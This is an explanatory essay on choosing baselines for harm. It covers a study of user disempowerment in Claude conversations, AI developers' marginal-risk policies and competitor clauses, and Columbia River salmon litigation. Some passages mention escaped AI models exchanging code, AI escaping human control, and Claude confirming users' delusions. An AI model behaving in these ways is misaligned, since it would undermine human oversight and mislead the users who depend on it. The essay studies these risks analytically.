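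The study calls people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion (reality distortion), a user might treat Claude as the judge of right and wrong (value judgment distortion), or a user might send a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it (action distortion).

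Unlike the definition in Oberman's model, this one concerns what happens to a person, not what the person can do. Losing a skill therefore does not count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. The researchers recorded reliance separately, as one of four factors that might make disempowerment more likely.

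One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
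| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The rates of severe potential are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this measure counts it as agreement when the model rates a moderate case severe. When the true rate is one in thousands, a few such errors can change the estimate a lot.

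The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message don't tell the chatbot.

The researchers tracked trends over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about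 them may also have dropped out of the sample, leaving a larger share of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

Users gave conversations with this potential more thumbs up than average. This is weak evidence for Oberman's assumption that reliance earns approval, because the ratings do not show whether the same person came to rely on Claude more.

The study has no comparison group of people who don't use AI, which is its main limitation for choosing a baseline. Its rates count conversations of a certain kind and don't measure what Claude changed. If Claude confirms someone's groundless suspicion about a partner, a friend might have confirmed it too. Something this serious happened in 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude. If friends did it in 1 in 500 conversations, talking to Claude instead could leave people with more accurate beliefs. If friends did it in only 1 in 10,000, Claude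 would be making things worse. The study can't show which is the case, or whether Claude made people vulnerable or vulnerable people turned to Claude.

It also examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone follows more of Claude's advice after a hundred conversations than after one, which is what the reliance model describes.

Adding a group of existing non-users would not be enough, because people who avoid AI probably differ from users in other ways too. *Who's in Charge?* calls for randomised trials, interviews and studies that follow users across many conversations. A trial that had some people go without a chatbot would measure a leave-one-out loss for each user. But the people without one would still deal with employers, officials and friends who used AI, so the trial would miss any loss of control that affected both groups equally.

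## AI companies that measure risk against competitors' models

AI companies face a similar problem when they assess a new model, because people who can't use it may be able to use a rival's. Several large developers have had to choose a baseline in practice for their published policies on judging risk. These policies cover catastrophes such as biological attacks or sabotage by an AI system, not the slow loss of human control. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) expressly left out "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role".

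Companies often assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, rather than its absolute risk, which is the total risk it poses. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability. It is easier to test how much further people get on a dangerous task with a model than without it. But "without it" could mean that people have no modern AI, or that they have every AI model except this one.

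### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, name these options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

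Suppose that in 2023 a team of amateurs had a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. Five companies then each release a model that raises that chance by 2 percentage points. A sixth company releases a model that is exactly as capable as the fifth.

| Release | Chance of success afterwards | Increase over 2023 | Increase over models already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 5% | 4 | 2 |
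| Third | 7% | 6 | 2 |
| Fourth | 9% | 8 | 2 |
| Fifth | 11% | 10 | 2 |
| Sixth | 11% | 10 | 0 |

If every company accepts any increase in risk below 5 points, they release all six models under the post-AI baseline. Under the pre-AI baseline, the third company holds its model back.

A post-AI baseline is both a leave-one-out baseline and a rolling one, so risk measured against it excludes earlier increases, and a model that duplicates an existing one appears to add no risk. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look safe under such a baseline while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

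The pre-AI baseline has a different weakness. It assigns 10 points to the sixth model without showing that withholding that model would not make anyone safer, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release it. The 10 points are still necessary for a government deciding whether the overall situation is tolerable. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

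Marginal risk also affects which dangers a policy covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers these policies especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" and is not "merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Most of the benefit office's tools would not meet that description if a rival vendor sold something similar.

### What the companies' policies allow

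The most detailed comparison is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. It reviewed the policies as they stood in October 2025. Thirteen organisations had published one, and at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

| Company | What its policy took into account in October 2025 |
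|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | Whether another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Whether public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta | Whether a catastrophe would happen without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | How much a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
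| Amazon | How much a model adds to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, let it lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also had to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it was more protective. OpenAI included the requirement to remain more protective to avoid a race to the bottom, but the requirement is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards.

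Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a similar clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

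Meta's test is the clearest example of a leave-one-out baseline. Suppose two companies release models that could each guide a terrorist group through making a nerve agent. If one model were removed, the group could still carry out the attack with the other, so neither reaches Meta's "critical" threshold. By the same test, none of the ten tools in the benefit office is critical. Williams and colleagues note that it was unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

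Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a provision for adjusting the security around a model if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security.

Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Williams and colleagues read the Code as permitting a company to make comparisons with open models when it decides how well to guard its own model against theft. That makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing something that anyone can download. They found it less clear whether a company may make the same comparison for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The Code also has signatories proceed only if they judge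 the systemic risks "stemming from the model" acceptable, which leaves room to argue about whether a risk stems from one model when a rival's would have produced it too.

### When matching a weaker rival adds no risk

A company that wants to match a rival's weaker safeguards has to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them. A company knows much less about a rival's model than about its own, and rivals may keep some safeguards secret.

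Even with perfect information, a company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, attackers must already know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack and only 20 know that a rival's model would provide it. If a better-known company lowers its safeguards to match, the other 80 can get help too, even though no new capability exists.

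Williams and colleagues say the condition about using two models together is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. A model might add little to any one competitor's model, yet fill the gap that had stopped an attacker. Similarly, in the air pollution example, the farms' ammonia was harmless until it met gases from homes and industry.

A company that relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's can cause many more accidents than the rival if it has more users. If the rival's model gives dangerous medical advice to one in 10,000 of its million users, 100 people receive it. If a company with 100 million users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, another 10,000 people receive such advice.

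Williams and colleagues also consider structural risks, which arise when models reshape the institutions and incentives around them. These are the risks closest to gradual disempowerment, and Williams and colleagues think they might grow with each new deployment. They are even more doubtful about applying the argument to loss-of-control events. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could roughly double the probability. Escaped models might also exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

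The argument for matching a competitor is therefore strongest when attackers are well informed and need only one capable model. Even then, small increases in risk can accumulate. One company might relax its safeguards because the effect is small, and another might then do the same, measuring its effect against the new, slightly worse baseline. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which a single company abandons its safeguards and competitors lower theirs to keep up.

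### How Anthropic's baseline changed

In September 2023, Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a world with search engines and textbooks but no advanced AI. It allowed for relaxing its safeguards if defences against an attack improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available for other reasons, but not because of other companies' language models. It wrote that the fact that those models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

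This was a joint non-deployment baseline, because it removed all advanced AI systems together and kept the rest of the world up to date. But the same document defined a catastrophic risk as harm that an AI model directly causes and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". If "it" means that particular model, the definition excludes any catastrophe that a rival's model would also have caused, and the baseline was supposed to rule out excluding harms for that reason.

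The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

A broader competitor clause followed in October 2024 and remained in version 2.2, seven months later. By then Anthropic was using different baselines for different decisions. It judged whether a model was dangerous by comparing what attackers without specialist knowledge could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. It could also consider what competitors were doing when deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needed. Anthropic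 could therefore find a model dangerous against the 2023 baseline and then use competitors' conduct to justify weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) reorganised the whole policy around competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and declined to promise that it would take the more ambitious industry-wide measures alone.

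Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker future safeguards and adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules can lead to the same safeguards when everyone knows what competitors are doing. When nobody knows, the old rule keeps the strong safeguards and the new rule doesn't require them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

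Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains its latest commitments on competitors. Once its models are capable enough to automate large research teams, Anthropic will delay development if necessary to contain catastrophic risk, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for their own safety. This second commitment could easily fail to apply because every competitor must meet the standard. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting it, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

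Version 3.4 also contains a 2023 baseline that version 3.0 lacked. It applies to the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic had revised in version 3.3 in May 2026. A model crosses this threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives an example of what "otherwise" means: a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without the footnote, a company could argue that the team would otherwise have used a competitor's model. By that reasoning, once two companies had models this capable, neither model would cross the threshold.

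Other rules limit how much Anthropic can rely on competitors as an excuse. It must acknowledge when a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if its marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must also disclose:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
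- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, in addition to the usual approval by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The Trust is a separate body that oversees parts of the policy.

So readers of these reports should be able to see both the total risk and the argument for adding to it. But Anthropic still decides for itself whether the total is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about version 3.0, writing that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

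Anthropic had to choose another baseline for its threshold on automated AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI progress to reach twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count steady progress that would have slowed without AI tools, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration and steady progress is weak evidence of that. Suppose progress ran at 2 units a year before AI contributed much, and is still 2 today but would be 1 without AI. AI has doubled progress compared with a present-day world without AI tools, but the threshold is not crossed because progress is no faster than before.

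Someone interested in human control might prefer the other comparison, with having no AI, because a research team that would lose half its output without AI is quite dependent on it. Anthropic has a separate test for whether its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, but a team can become dependent long before that.

### Criticism of the change

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which they thought made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Their view improved on a closer reading, because Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and they preferred an honest account of its constraints to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had retained both the commitment to pause and the competitor clause, it would have had an incentive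 to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

They also point out that, by the collective-action argument, a company that thinks only rules for everyone can solve the problem should press hard for such rules. They thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required.

A much harsher criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market launch. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that, by Anthropic's own account, could escape human control. It also accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and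 Turing Award winners.

Whether Anthropic weakened its pledges depends partly on the baseline. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy weakened none of the safeguards already in place, but it is weaker than what Anthropic had promised to do in future, because the company no longer commits unilaterally to protecting its models against theft by the most capable states. The claim that it weakened its pledges quietly is harder to defend, since Anthropic announced the rewrite and published its reasons.

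The accusation of racing is about absolute risk. The signatories think that building a system likely to escape human control is reckless no matter who else is trying. Anthropic's published defence is about marginal risk. The company argues that the world could be less safe if it stopped and others did not. Both could be right, because they address different parts of the question.

### Whether one developer's restraint lowers the risk

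Companies in other industries can seldom justify weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor is more dangerous. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, under a principle called GAMAB, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. A competitor clause instead lets a company lower its safety standards towards those of the least safe developer. The closest precedent Williams and colleagues offer is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

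Critics of marginal risk also object that small increases add up. If ten companies each raise the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point a month, every company can call its contribution small while the total rises by 10 points a month. A company can also reduce the marginal risk of each release by releasing models more often. Twelve monthly releases that add 1 point each raise the risk as much as one yearly release that adds 12, but each is easier to approve. A limit on total risk, like the limits on total emissions in pollution law, would address both problems.

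These critics have also argued that a developer's marginal risk can't be very small, because the world has only three to ten leading developers. If the developers share the risk equally, each accounts for between a tenth and a third of it, and even a tenth of a serious risk of human extinction is unacceptable.

One reply is that the division doesn't work when the risk is high. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 10% chance of being aligned well enough to prevent a catastrophe, including one from any later AI. With one developer, the risk is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. With two, the chance that at least one builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, so the risk is 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%.

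| Developers | Chance that someone builds the AI | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total. Because the three are interchangeable, each can correctly say this about itself. Their leave-one-out losses sum to 8.64 of the 89.28 points, while their stand-alone losses sum to 216. Each developer's Shapley share is 29.76 points, the equal division the critics had in mind.

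The harm is overdetermined, or very nearly so, because the catastrophe would probably still happen if any one developer stopped. The reply corrects the critics' arithmetic but strengthens their case against using marginal risk to justify a release. The risk falls by 2.88 points if one developer stops, 17.28 if two stop, and 89.28 if all three stop. An agreement among all three to stop would therefore reduce the risk by far more than the sum of the reductions from each stopping alone. A developer that believed these figures would have little selfish reason to continue if it could trust the others to stop.

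Equal division works much better when the risk is low. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97% and each adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. Equal division fails again if the developers' risks are closely linked. If they all use the same safety method, and it has a 10% chance of being fatally flawed, the risk is about 10% whether one developer uses it or ten do, and the marginal risk of the tenth is close to zero.

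The same model can illustrate Anthropic's argument for continuing. Suppose one of the three developers is more careful and has a 25% chance of aligning its AI, while its rivals still have 10%. All three are equally likely to be first, so the average chance of alignment is 15% and the risk is 0.992 × 0.85, or 84.3%. If the careful developer left, the risk would rise to 86.4%. Staying reduces the risk as long as the developer's own chance of aligning its AI is above about 19%. That threshold is well above its rivals' 10% because its presence also makes it more likely that someone builds the AI.

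But this calculation assumes that the rivals behave the same way whether or not the careful developer competes with them. If the extra competition made them rush and halved their chance of alignment to 5%, the risk with all three would be 87.6%, and the careful developer would make things worse by staying. Its departure might also influence the rivals. Williams and Freund thought that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled danger and could have prompted collective action. In the original version of the model, a developer whose pause persuaded one rival to stop would lower the risk by 17.28 points, six times the reduction from pausing alone.

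## Salmon and dams on the Columbia River

A company that measures its new AI model against its rivals' models treats the danger those models already pose as background. US agencies have argued in court for about thirty years over whether they may treat existing dams the same way. The dams, on the Columbia River and its largest tributary, the Snake, harm salmon and steelhead trout. These fish hatch in fresh water, swim to the ocean to grow, and return upriver to spawn. Young salmon from the upper Snake once reached the ocean in two or three days, according to KSAT's *Judge orders changes to Columbia and Snake River dam operations* (2026), but the journey past eight dams can now take weeks. Turbines kill some of them, and the slow, warm reservoirs expose the rest to heat and predators.

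Dams are only one cause of the decline. In the 1980s, the body now called the Northwest Power and Conservation Council estimated that 10 million to 16 million adult salmon and steelhead had once returned to the Columbia each year, and that about 2.5 million still did. It attributed 5 million to 11 million of the lost fish to hydropower and the rest to causes such as fishing, logging and farming.

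Two federal laws apply to the dams. The Endangered Species Act can block an agency's plan, while the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) only requires the agency to study and publish the plan's consequences before going ahead. The laws use different baselines, so the harms counted under each can differ.

### The baseline in the Endangered Species Act

Under section 7 of the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must ensure that its actions are not likely to jeopardize the continued existence of any species listed as threatened or endangered. The regulations define jeopardizing a species as appreciably reducing the likelihood of "both the survival and recovery" of the species in the wild.

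The agency planning the action has to consult an expert agency. On the Columbia, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation run the dams and consult the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which writes a report called a biological opinion. If NMFS finds jeopardy, the agencies must change the plan.

A biological opinion considers the current status of the species, the effects of the proposed action and the "environmental baseline". The regulations in force in 2004 defined this baseline as the past and present effects of all human activities in the area, plus the expected effects of federal projects that had already been through consultation. The opinion also considers "cumulative effects", which in this law means only the effects of future state and private activities in the area.

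NMFS can add the effects of the action to such a baseline and ask whether the species could survive the total, or it can use the baseline only for comparison and ask how much worse the action would make things. Most of the litigation is over which of these methods NMFS should use.

### The 2004 opinion

In 2000, NMFS concluded that the proposed operation of the dams would jeopardize eight species of salmon and steelhead, though it thought hatcheries, habitat restoration and other measures elsewhere could prevent this. A district court rejected that opinion in 2003 because some of those measures were too uncertain. NMFS then found in a new opinion that operating the dams from 2004 to 2014 would not jeopardize any of the thirteen listed species in the area. It reached this finding by changing its method, and did not point to any improvement in the condition of the fish or in how the dams affected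 them.

NMFS put the dams themselves in the baseline, along with the past and present effects of how the agencies had run them. It also included some future operations for power, irrigation and flood control that it considered "nondiscretionary", meaning the agencies had no choice about them. It then compared the proposed operation with a "reference operation", a hypothetical way of running the same dams that NMFS considered the best possible for the fish. It looked at the wider condition of a species only if this comparison showed an appreciable net effect.

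Comparing a plan with the best possible alternative was less strict here than it sounds, because the reference operation included everything NMFS thought the agencies had to do anyway. Fish killed by those activities died under both operations, so their deaths did not count against the plan. The method that divided blame among warehouse robots made a similar comparison but found a lot of blame. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 young fish start downriver and 600 of them would reach the sea under the proposed operation.

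| Compared with | Fish that would reach the sea | Deaths attributed to the proposed operation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference operation, with power, irrigation and flood control partly fixed | 620 | 20 |
| The same dams, run only for the fish | 750 | 150 |
| No dams | 900 | 300 |

NMFS did have a real problem. If the action under review is the operation of the dams, a baseline without the action should contain dams that nobody operates. It isn't clear what that means, since the result depends on whether the gates are open or shut. Impact penalties raised the same difficulty, because "doing nothing" made little sense for an agent driving a car. The baseline may have to include some hypothetical operation, but the assessment then depends heavily on what the assessor assumes about that operation.

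### Why the court rejected it

The leading decision is *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008). In it, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with a lower court that the 2004 opinion was unlawful.

The court first rejected the idea that so much of the dams' operation was outside the agencies' control. Congress had required the agencies to provide flood control and sell power, but it had left them to decide how, and how much, and those decisions were subject to the Act. NMFS admitted that it had used the reference operation to avoid working out exactly how much discretion the agencies had.

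The court objected mainly that NMFS had compared the action's effects with the baseline instead of adding them to it. NMFS had argued that it needed a full analysis only if the action was appreciably worse for the fish than baseline conditions. The court answered that this would allow a species to be destroyed gradually, as long as each step was modest enough, and called this a "slow slide into oblivion". The hundred small losses of control in the percentage example follow the same pattern.

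The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) objected that adding an action's effects to existing harm would make agencies answer for everything that had ever happened to the salmon, and would block all federal action once a species was in trouble. The court disagreed, because an agency jeopardizes a species only if it causes new harm, so it may still take actions that leave the species no worse off. But it may not push a species from precarious survival into likely extinction, or deepen the jeopardy of a species already in jeopardy.

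Quoting one of its earlier cases, the Ninth Circuit added that the question is what the agency's action might do in the conditions that actually exist, not the agency's "proportional share of responsibility" for the decline. A Shapley share of the damage would therefore be the wrong figure for this decision, even if someone could calculate it. The court's test still compares the future with the present, but it allows less harm the closer the species is to extinction. A rule that allows any loss below a fixed percentage lacks this protection.

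In its 2004 method, NMFS had also considered only survival, not recovery. The court pointed out that a species can often survive with little chance of recovering. The requirement to consider recovery matters for the baseline too, because the Act aims to bring species to the point where they no longer need its protection, and that target stays the same when the population declines.

The court's test depends on the agencies having proposed to run all the dams as a single action, a fact the court had no need to discuss. Suppose eight dams each kill 5% of the young fish that reach them, so that 66.3% survive the journey, and suppose the run needs 75% to sustain itself. Removing any one dam would raise survival only to 69.8%, so an assessor who took the dams one at a time would find that no single dam determined whether the run could sustain itself. Three would have to be removed to save it. Because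 NMFS reviews the eight together, it has to consider their combined effect.

### Existing dams under the rules since 2008

The Ninth Circuit included the dams' existence in the baseline but excluded their operation. In 2019, the two federal wildlife agencies, NMFS and the Fish and Wildlife Service, made a similar distinction in their regulations. They defined the baseline as the condition of the species without the consequences of the proposed action, including the consequences of ongoing activities and existing facilities that are "not within the agency's discretion to modify". They also said that a consultation must cover all the discretionary operations in a proposal, even those the agency plans to leave unchanged.

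The 2024 revision changed only the wording. It replaced "consequences" with "impacts" in the passage about existing facilities, deleted "ongoing", and specified that the facilities and activities were federal. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) wrote that, apart from some provisions on reducing incidental harm, the revision did not change existing practice.

A dispute over a newer biological opinion, from 2020, tested these definitions. In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 2026), the environmental groups suing the agencies argued that NMFS had repeated its mistake by assessing only the changes to the dams' operation. The court's opinion illustrates their argument with a dam that normally kills 1,000 fish and would kill 900 under a new plan. An assessor who puts normal operation in the baseline will conclude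 that the plan saves 100 fish. But the plan also kills 900, which could wipe out the species if there are only 1,100 fish.

The government replied that NMFS had not used a reference operation this time and that the 2019 definition allowed its approach. Judge Michael Simon rejected both points in February 2026. NMFS had kept repeating the sentence about what agencies cannot modify without identifying which operations it meant. By focusing on the changes, it had put existing operations in the baseline without saying so. He thought the 2019 definition did not alter the Ninth Circuit's rule, since that court had already distinguished between what agencies can and cannot change.

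This was a preliminary ruling on a shortened record, and Simon left the final decision on the 2020 opinion for later. He also criticized NMFS for relying on uncertain benefits and for its treatment of climate change and recovery. But his order immediately required the dams to generate less power and let more water past. *Judge orders protective measures for Columbia River salmon* (Schick, 2026) reports that the order largely restored measures from an agreement that the Trump administration had cancelled. The government appealed, and in April it asked for a stay, arguing that the order threatened irreparable harm to the electric grid (U.S. government, 2026).

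In November 2025, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) proposed to return to the 2019 wording on existing facilities and to specify that the baseline is the "current condition" of the species, evaluated at the time of the proposed action. Their *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025) presents this as a clarification of existing practice. The new wording would make the baseline more clearly a rolling one, because each new consultation would start from the species' condition at that time. A rolling baseline is harmless if NMFS adds the action's effects to it, as the Ninth Circuit requires, but not if NMFS only compares the effects with it.

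Another part of the proposal could matter more. Under the marked-up text from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2025), one reason to decide that an action did not cause a consequence is that the consequence would occur "regardless of whether the proposed action goes forward". This rule uses the leave-one-out baseline. It makes sense when a drought would kill the fish anyway. But if two projects would each dry up the same stream, both could be found not to have caused the harm, because the stream would still dry up if only one went forward.

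In March 2026, a federal court in California struck down several existing consultation rules, including the 2019 definition of "effects of the action". *Endangered Species Act Evolving* (Ibrahim, 2026) does not list the definition of the baseline among the affected provisions. In April, Ibrahim expected the wildlife agencies to publish their final consultation rules before the end of the year. In July, the Department of the Interior's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* announced changes that dealt with other parts of the Act. Until new consultation rules take effect, the 2024 wording of the baseline applies, together with the Ninth Circuit's reading of the law. A bill in the House of Representatives would define the baseline in the Act itself.

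### The case for leaving out what an agency cannot change

There is a good argument for including things an agency cannot change in the baseline. The Supreme Court accepted it in 2007, in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife*, when it held that section 7 covers only discretionary actions. If a statute requires an agency to do something, the agency has no power to ensure that doing it will be harmless. The Corps can decide how much water to send over a dam instead of through the turbines, but it cannot remove the dam without Congress. A finding by NMFS that the dam's existence jeopardized the salmon would not help the Corps decide how to run the dam next spring.

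The agency has a say in what counts as unalterable, so it can make its plan easier to approve by claiming less discretion, which moves more of its harm into the baseline. To address this, the Ninth Circuit looked at what Congress had actually prescribed, and Judge Simon asked NMFS to identify the operations it was leaving out, which seems like a minimal requirement.

Discretion can also shrink over time. The 1930s engineers of the first big Columbia dams had a choice that their successors don't have. Similarly, once the benefit office's caseworkers have retired, its auditors might treat the AI tools as something the office cannot change. The auditors would then have a reason not to count the harm, because the office could no longer reverse its decision.

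The harm included in the baseline continues even when the agency is right about the limits of its authority. Congress could remove the dams, but section 7 does not require it to consult anyone before leaving them in place. The Endangered Species Act provides only for an assessment for the Corps. An assessment for Congress would need a different baseline.

### The no-action alternative

NEPA, which dates from 1970, requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it takes any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement compares the proposal with alternatives, including the no-action alternative, in which the agency does not go ahead with the proposal.

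For a new dam, "no action" means a river without the dam. For an existing dam, it usually means continuing with the present plan. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees NEPA, explained in 1981 that "no action" can have this meaning when an agency is revising a plan for something it already runs. It reasoned that imagining no management at all would be a useless academic exercise.

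Under NEPA, the no-action alternative means that the agency carries on with its current plan, and it may already have been acting for eighty years. This differs from the inaction baseline used with impact penalties, which assumes that the agent has done nothing since the start. When a new plan is compared with the current one, any harm that would continue under both cancels out.

In 2016, the district court ordered the agencies running the Columbia River dams to prepare a comprehensive impact statement, hoping this would lead to new solutions. The agencies completed the statement in 2020. Its no-action alternative was to keep running the dams as they had in September 2016. Judge Simon later described the result as "business-as-usual".

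But an impact statement compares several alternatives, and one in the 2020 statement was to breach the four dams on the lower Snake River. The agencies studied this option even though only Congress could authorize it. The biological opinion from the same year included the existence of those dams in the baseline, so nobody had to ask how the salmon would do without them. NEPA's weaker legal force may make such options easier to study, since studying one doesn't commit the agency to it. The agencies chose a different alternative, as NEPA allowed.

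### Cumulative impact and past actions

Comparing alternatives shows what would change, but not how much the fish have already lost or what else is about to happen to them. Regulations from 1978 covered this gap by requiring agencies to consider "cumulative impact", defined as the effect of the proposed action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them. Under this definition, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". The regulations also barred agencies from treating a significant action as insignificant by breaking it into small parts.

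A hypothetical example shows how this changes the assessment. A river once had 100,000 salmon and now has 10,000, and the stock will collapse if it falls below 9,900. A proposed water intake would kill 200 salmon.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of today's stock would the intake kill? | 2% |
| What share of the original stock would it kill? | 0.2% |
| How much of the original stock would be gone with the intake in place? | 90.2% |
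| Would the remaining 9,800 fish survive as a stock? | No |

All four answers describe the same 200 fish. The original stock is the stricter baseline for the total loss, which comes to 90.2%. But it makes the intake's effect look ten times smaller than today's stock does, because the same number of deaths is a smaller share of a bigger population. A developer who wanted a low figure could reasonably quote 0.2% and call it the historical perspective. Neither 0.2% of the original stock nor 2% of today's shows that the intake would destroy the stock. To see that, an assessor has to add the 200 deaths to the past losses and compare the number of fish left with the number the salmon need to survive.

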